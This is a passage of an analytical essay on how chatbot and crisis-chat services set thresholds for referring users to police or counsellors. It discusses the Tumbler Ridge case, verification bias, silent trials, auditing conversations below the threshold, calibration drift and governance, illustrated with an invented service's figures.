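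Canada may add its own duty. Daily Sabah's *Canada warns OpenAI to boost safety or face gov't action* quotes Justice Minister Sean Fraser as saying the government would make changes if OpenAI did not do so very quickly. Owen and Hayes urged ministers to bring chatbots under a revised Online Harms Act. A law that only punished failures to report would repeat the problem in Tennessee, because companies would report anything that might later look like a warning.

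### Calling sooner or later

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police may know things the company does not. Suppose a conversation suggests a 1% chance of an attack. An officer finds that neighbours have reported threats by the same person, and such reports are 20 times as common among people who go on to attack as among those who do not. The odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a risk of about 17%. A company that waits until its own evidence is overwhelming will withhold many weak signals that would have mattered when combined with what the police know.

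This supports referring cases for a records check, but not sending officers to every address. The check takes little time and does no harm to most innocent people if the police delete the report when they find nothing. If they keep it, a false alarm could show up years later when someone applies for a job or crosses a border.

The main argument against referral is privacy. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Her question is more pressing in countries where the police persecute dissidents or gay people. A company with users worldwide cannot safely apply the same referral rule in every country, even to identical conversations.

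A lower threshold could also drive away the people it is meant to find. According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar wrote in autumn 2025 that she disliked the newer ChatGPT and would use another company's AI, and her use then fell by more than 90%. She was complaining about cautious answers rather than police referrals, but someone who feared a referral could leave just as easily. In a 2014 paper comparing American states over time, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws imposing a mandatory duty to warn on therapists increased homicides by 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous patients. Other differences between the states could explain some of the increase, and people may not treat a chatbot as they treat a therapist.

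For threats to others, a fairly low threshold seems right for a records check by a specialised police unit, and a much higher one for a visit. This depends on such a unit existing and on the company trusting it to go no further if the records show nothing. Where neither condition holds, the company has good reason to wait for stronger evidence.

### Making the operator count the responders' time

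Police have faced a similar problem with burglar alarms, which private companies sell and police answer. According to Rana Sampson's guide for the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 94% to 98% of these alarms are false. In December 2000, police in Salt Lake City stopped responding to most burglar alarms until a private guard or another witness had checked them, and alarm calls to police fell by about 90%. The cost of false alarms shifted back to the alarm companies and their customers, which gave them a reason to reduce the number.

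A chatbot company already does some checking when its reviewers read flagged conversations. A government could charge the company for each referral to make it pay for the checking that outside responders do. In the earlier example, a fee equal to the 10 units of police time would raise the threshold of the company that fears blame from 1% to 12/202, or 5.9%. That company would no longer refer people in band C, whose visits did more harm than good. But the same fee would raise the other company's threshold from 40% to 50%, making it barely willing to refer even band A. A levy based on the number of users would be safer because it would fund responders without discouraging any single referral.

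Companies and responders could also agree on how many cases to send. If a police unit can properly check 20 referrals a day, the company can set its threshold to send about 20, as the invented service does with its 200 transfers. Threats that appear immediate should be exempt from the limit, and the company should report how many other cases it held back. Otherwise, it could use a small police budget as an excuse for not reporting threats. OpenAI could negotiate such a limit through the direct point of contact it promised Canada. Crisis lines need a similar agreement that covers all the companies sending them users, since each company sees only the users it sends.

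Any agreed number of referrals will soon be wrong unless responders report what they found. A code for "no concern", "needed help" or "serious threat", without names or details, would be enough to check whether a company's risk scores are calibrated. If 30 of 200 referrals proved serious, the true rate would probably be between about 10% and 20%. OpenAI could have an estimate that precise every quarter.

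Companies also need a shared standard, or a dangerous user can move to whichever service reports least. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues for enforceable duties rather than voluntary promises. It describes reported talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations and decide whether to notify the police. That would take the decision away from people who fear a lawsuit or a loss of users. The experts would have fears of their own, though, and would need enough staff to read the cases.

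A phrase such as "imminent and credible" is too vague to serve as a standard for referrals, since OpenAI's own staff disagreed about whether Van Rootselaar's conversations showed an imminent risk. Sample conversations, each marked with the correct response, would be harder to interpret loosely, and some should describe violence that is months away. The standard should also require companies to send the chatbot's replies along with the user's messages, so that the police can see whether a violent plan came from the user or the chatbot.

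## Testing the threshold and finding the emergencies it misses

A counsellor who takes a transfer usually learns within minutes whether the person needed her, but nobody checks the conversations that stay with the software. With 200 places a day and a fixed threshold, staff at the invented service therefore find out about the 142 false alarms but not about the 42 emergencies that were never transferred.

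Almost every mistake managers hear about is a false alarm, so a threshold can look too low when it is far too high, which pushes them to raise it further. OpenAI's count of its police referrals doesn't show missed emergencies either, because it leaves out the people the company never referred.

### Why the service's own records mislead

Suppose complaints from families reveal four of the 42 missed emergencies each day. A manager who counts only known cases will divide 58 by 62 and report a sensitivity of 94%, when the true figure is 58%.

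Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when doctors choose which patients get the definitive test partly on the basis of an earlier result. Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which outcomes are known. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the first idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes and the second to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. It also cites evidence that uneven testing biases the data used to train models. If the chat service retrains its classifier only on transferred conversations, the classifier gets no examples of the emergencies it missed.

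In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) simulated hospitals that checked every patient an algorithm had flagged but only a sample of the rest. Treating the checked patients as representative of all patients overstated the algorithm's sensitivity by an average of 12.9 percentage points.

Statisticians can correct for unchecked cases, but the method depends on why those cases went unchecked, as *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains. Correction is easier if the chance of a check depends only on the score and other recorded facts. A random sample meets this condition because the service sets the chance of a check itself. Checks prompted by family complaints don't, because families are more likely to complain when something terrible has happened.

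If the service counts a transfer as an emergency only when a suicide attempt follows, every transfer that prevents an attempt will look like a false alarm. Counsellors should instead record, at the end of each conversation, whether the person needed a responder.

### How an early estimate can become permanent

Suppose the service hires enough counsellors to try transferring people in band C, and none of the first 20 is in an emergency. If the true risk is 4%, this happens 44% of the time. If the service concludes that band C is safe and stops the transfers, it will get no more evidence about band C, so it will never discover its mistake.

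Saketos and colleagues tested an algorithm that makes this error. It treats the average accuracy seen so far at each level of the language model's confidence as the true accuracy, and experts check only the answers it sends them. Across 100,000 medical exam questions, its total loss was 2,237 units higher than that of the best possible policy, with a wrong answer counted as one unit. For an otherwise identical algorithm that used pessimistic estimates, the excess was 100 units. On one set of mathematics problems, the first algorithm's excess loss varied by chance from 11 units in one run to 10,658 in another, and the runs that consulted the experts less tended to do worse.

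The pessimistic algorithm, KL-PBD, combines these estimates with the queue-dependent rule. For each confidence level, it assumes the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the experts' reviews. If *n* reviews have found a share *h* of answers correct, and there will be *T* questions in all, KL-PBD uses the smallest accuracy *q* for which

*n* × kl(*h*, *q*) ≤ ln *T* + ln ln *T*.

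The function kl(*h*, *q*) = *h* ln(*h*/*q*) + (1 − *h*) ln((1 − *h*)/(1 − *q*)) measures how far the observed share is from the assumed accuracy. When every reviewed answer is correct, it reduces to −ln *q*. With *T* at 100,000, the right-hand side is about 14, so *q* is *e* raised to the power −14/*n*. KL-PBD therefore assumes an accuracy of 50% after 20 correct answers out of 20, and 93% after 200 out of 200. Because it probably underestimates accuracy at confidence levels with few reviews, the experts receive more of those questions and the estimate improves.

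A crisis service can't copy this directly, because assuming the worst about band D would mean offering counsellors almost 100,000 conversations a day. KL-PBD also assumes that the software's accuracy never changes, and its reviews can end once its confidence is high enough. A service whose users and software keep changing needs some permanent checks. Reading a sample of conversations for these checks takes much less staff time than transferring people.

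### Replay, silent running and a staged launch

Before changing a threshold, a service can replay old conversations through the software and count the transfers each setting would have produced. Mehta and colleagues tested their children's intensive care model in a similar way. They trained it on admissions from 2014 to 2020 and replayed those from 2021 and 2022, rescoring each child every 1, 2 or 12 hours. They also tried ignoring repeat alerts for 12 or 24 hours. For each combination, they varied the threshold and compared the number of alerts with the share of emergencies that had an alert in the previous 24 hours.

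The hospital could count its misses because staff record every cardiac arrest, whether or not an alert came first. A chat service has no such record for most users. With replay, the service can estimate its workload well, but it can count only the emergencies that somebody already knew about.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the new system scores live cases while the current one still makes the decisions. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that this shows the real mix of cases, which old training data may not reflect. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends checking calibration, delays, missing data, results for different groups, and how often patients differ from those the model was built for.

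The most important check in a silent trial is whether the model's output matches what was actually wrong with patients in the clinic, and many trials leave it out. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported technical measures such as sensitivity, but far fewer made this check. During a silent trial, a chat service should have people read a sample of conversations, including some that neither the current system nor the new one would escalate. The software does not act on the new scores at this stage, so if the new system gives a high score to someone the current one would not escalate, a reviewer should read the conversation the same day and offer help if needed.

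The service can then apply the new threshold to a random tenth of its users. This group will include only about ten emergencies a day, so the stage has to last for weeks. This stage also won't test the queue properly, because counsellors may have enough idle time for a tenth of the extra transfers but not for all of them. The service should therefore pause again when the threshold covers half of its users, and watch the evening waits before extending it further.

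### Auditing conversations below the threshold

After launch, the service needs a permanent audit of conversations it did not escalate. The simplest kind is a random sample. With 42 emergencies among 99,800 conversations, reviewers would have to read 3 × 99,800 / 42, or about 7,100 conversations, to find three emergencies on average. At three minutes each, that would take 356 hours, more than three times as long as the counsellors spend on a day's transfers.

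Emergencies are much easier to find just below the threshold.

| Conversations not escalated | Number a day | Emergencies among them | Conversations read per emergency found | Reading time per emergency found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of band B | 80 | 12 | 7 | 20 minutes |
| Band C | 500 | 20 | 25 | 75 minutes |
| Band D | 99,220 | 10 | 9,922 | 496 hours |
| All three, sampled at random | 99,800 | 42 | 2,376 | 119 hours |

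Suppose reviewers read a random tenth of the 580 conversations from bands B and C each day, and 100 from band D. This takes just under eight hours. Each emergency they find must then count for all the similar conversations they did not read. In general,

estimated missed emergencies = sum over bands of (conversations in the band / conversations read) × emergencies found.

Each emergency the audit finds in band B or C counts as 10, and each one in band D counts as 992. On an average day, the audit finds about 3.2 emergencies in bands B and C, which count as 32. Adding these 32 to the 58 escalated emergencies gives a sensitivity of 64%, whereas adding the unweighted 3.2 would give 95%. Over 90 days, the estimate for bands B and C would be accurate to within about three emergencies a day.

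Band D is still the problem. In 90 days the reviewers would read 9,000 of its conversations and expect to find 0.9 emergencies, so they would have a 40% chance of finding none. Finding none would not show that band D was safe. If emergencies occur at a rate *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* conversations is about *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Under the resulting "rule of three", the rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n* after an audit that finds nothing. Here that is 3/9,000, or about 33 emergencies a day in band D. The service should then report a sensitivity between 47% and 64%, a range that includes the true 58%, because it has no good reason to choose a single figure.

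The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use in drug safety and warns that it can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is.

Reviewers should read bands B and C to find people who need help, but almost all the uncertainty about the total comes from band D, so the best sample depends on the purpose. Sampling by risk helps less when the score separates cases poorly. In the simulations by Tang and colleagues, shifting reviews towards riskier groups reduced the error by only about 4%, even when risk was a strong guide to where the misses were. It gave no consistent benefit with real records of breast cancer patients. The gain is much larger in the invented service because someone in band B is about 1,500 times as likely to be in an emergency as someone in band D.

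The same records show how imprecise a small audit can be. Among 2,503 patients whose charts four of the researchers had reviewed, an algorithm detected 63% of the cancers that returned within three years. Tang and colleagues then simulated an audit by choosing 125 patients at random from those the algorithm had not flagged and ignoring the outcomes of the other unflagged patients. In 95% of 500 repeats, the estimated sensitivity fell between 45% and 87%.

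Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when emergencies are rare. If a reviewer wrongly calls one ordinary conversation in 1,000 an emergency, the 9,000 readings from band D will yield nine false emergencies and about one real one. After weighting, the service would estimate that it misses about 100 emergencies a day in that band. A second person should therefore read every apparent emergency from band D before it enters the estimate. Reviewers will also miss cases, because a person who hides suicidal thoughts from the software also hides them from anyone who reads the transcript. Follow-up surveys and reports from families can show what these missed cases look like, but the service should keep cases found this way out of the weighted total.

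The invented service's counsellors have time for this audit. Together they have about 92 idle hours a day under the fixed threshold and about 44 under the one that changes with the queue, and they can stop reading whenever a transfer arrives. They should read conversations within hours, because some of the people they find will still be in danger. Contacting three people a day would take another hour and a half of counselling. Privacy is a harder problem, since most of the people whose conversations reviewers read are in no danger and never asked for a human. The service should tell users about the audit and hide names from reviewers unless someone needs help.

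### What to track

| Measure | Source | How soon a serious change would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, with its range | Weighted audit | Weeks for bands B and C, many months for band D |
| Positive predictive value | Counsellors' records of each transfer | Days |
| Waiting time, including the longest waits | Queue records | Hours |
| Share of escalations answered | Queue records, including people who leave | A day |
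| Response rate | Test cases with known emergencies | About three months |
| Errors by language, age and other groups | Audit and transfer records for each group | Months |

The measures that change fastest are mostly about workload and false alarms, while those that reveal missed emergencies change slowly. A manager who reacts to the earliest changes will therefore tend to raise the threshold. Raising it will also improve the predictive value, even as the service misses more people, so anyone reading that figure should also check the sensitivity.

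Differences between groups take longest to measure. A service needs about 375 emergencies from a group to estimate a sensitivity near 58% to within five percentage points. If 5% of the invented service's users write in Spanish and are at the same risk as everyone else, that many would occur in 75 days. A one-in-ten sample would find few of the missed emergencies. Reviewers could instead spend about an hour and a half a day reading all of the roughly 29 Spanish conversations that bands B and C leave with the software.

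A group may have no known misses only because few of its emergencies have been checked. If the service has checked 30 emergencies among teenagers and found that it escalated all of them, the rule of three still allows a miss rate of up to 10%. Many services also do not know their users' age or ethnicity, and would have to ask volunteers.

When the same score means a different risk in different groups, a single threshold will treat the groups differently. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that setting a separate threshold for each type of X-ray machine cut the number of mammograms flagged by AI by nearly a third. A chat service could set a separate threshold for each language, but correcting the scores is better because a score of 15% then means the same risk in Spanish as in English.

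### Calibration and drift

Transfers give a quick check on calibration above the threshold. The invented service transfers 840 people from band B in a week, and if their risk is 15%, it should find about 126 emergencies. With chance variation, the count would usually fall between 106 and 146. A count of 168 would mean that the true risk was nearer 20% and the scores were too low.

The same check barely works in band D. If emergencies there doubled from 10 to 20 a day, the expected number in a 90-day audit would rise only from 0.9 to 1.8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The service should also track how many conversations fall in each band, because these counts change immediately and can be used without knowing outcomes. If band B grew from 200 conversations a day to 300, either more people would be in danger or the scores would have shifted, and reviewers could read a sample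 to find out which.

A fixed set of old conversations helps to locate the cause. If their scores change after an update, the software has changed, because it is scoring the same conversations. If their scores stay the same while results on live conversations get worse, the users have probably changed. Counsellors and reviewers can also judge some of these old conversations at intervals, without knowing which ones are from the fixed set, to show whether their standards have changed.

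People's standards can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. If the reviewers who read bands A to C in the invented service declined as much, the rate at which they passed on false alarms would rise from about 119 a day to 195. The counsellors would run out of places even though the software and the users had not changed.

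Mou and colleagues propose software that uses an expert's recent accuracy to decide whether to pass on the next case. In their simulations, it made the combined system more accurate than methods that ignore time. But the software can measure the expert's accuracy only on cases it passes on, and it relies on the last known result until it passes on another. An expert who recovers after a break may therefore still look unreliable until she gets another case. Pessimism about the software is meant to avoid this problem.

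### A threshold that changed after two weeks

A silent trial in London shows how monitoring can lead to a new threshold. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites over the winter of 2023–24, without letting its results affect any woman's care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). They had used older images to set a threshold for each of two screening services, and wanted the AI to recall women for further tests at a rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's.

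After about two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human readers. Learning the women's final outcomes would take years, so the researchers used the recall rate instead and raised both thresholds. The AI's rate then fell to 6.7% at the first service, exactly two points above the human reader's. At the second it fell to 10%, still more than five points above the human reader's, so that threshold needed further work.

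The system still ranked breasts with cancer above those without as well as it had on the older images, which suggests the threshold was the problem rather than the model. Kelly and colleagues suspected several causes, including newer X-ray machines and human readers who had become more selective. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

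The recall rate can show that there are too many alarms, but it gives little information about missed cancers. The trial included only 73 screen-detected cancers, too few to show whether the higher thresholds made the AI miss more. Two months of data were also not enough to compare groups of women. Kelly and colleagues estimated that such a comparison would require 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

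### When to act, and who decides

If the scores still rank people well but the number of transfers no longer matches staff capacity, the service should correct any miscalibration and then set a new threshold. The threshold based on the harms of misses and false alarms should change only when there is new evidence about those harms.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a model that ranks conversations poorly. The service needs a better model if the audit keeps finding emergencies in band D, if band B turns out to be no riskier than band C, or if one group's emergencies get scores as low as everyone else's ordinary conversations. If ranking suddenly gets worse after an update, engineers should restore the earlier version before they look for the cause.

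A service needs more staff when its scores are accurate and people still go without help. The invented service is in this position, because 32 emergencies a day fall between its two thresholds. Long waits, unanswered transfers and a response rate that drops on busy shifts also suggest a staff shortage, although a response rate that falls on quiet shifts more likely means that staff distrust the alarms.

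The service should write down its limits in advance, because some readings will look bad by chance. If it tracks six measures for each of ten groups, about three of the 60 readings will fall outside a 95% range in every round even when nothing is wrong. Requiring a second bad reading before changing the threshold avoids most of these false alarms. The service should still investigate any confirmed missed emergency immediately, since it may reveal a kind of case the software never recognises.

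Different people should control different changes. A shift supervisor can adjust the threshold as the queue changes, within a range that the clinical lead has approved. Engineers can propose corrections to the scores, but a clinician should approve them. A group of clinicians and users who do not manage the budget should set the ratio between the two harms, and the auditors should report to that group.

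Some British hospitals already separate the technical work from the approval. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system that can report 124 kinds of finding. Each site must choose in advance which findings move a patient up the queue. Staff run the system silently, model how each choice would affect sensitivity and workload, and need local clinical safety approval before it goes live. It is less clear how well such arrangements last, because *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change and retire their models in routine use.

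Raising the threshold beyond the approved range should be the hardest change to make, because the people who would have reached a counsellor under the old threshold will not know to complain. The clinical lead should have to give a written reason and set a date when the old threshold returns unless somebody renews the change.
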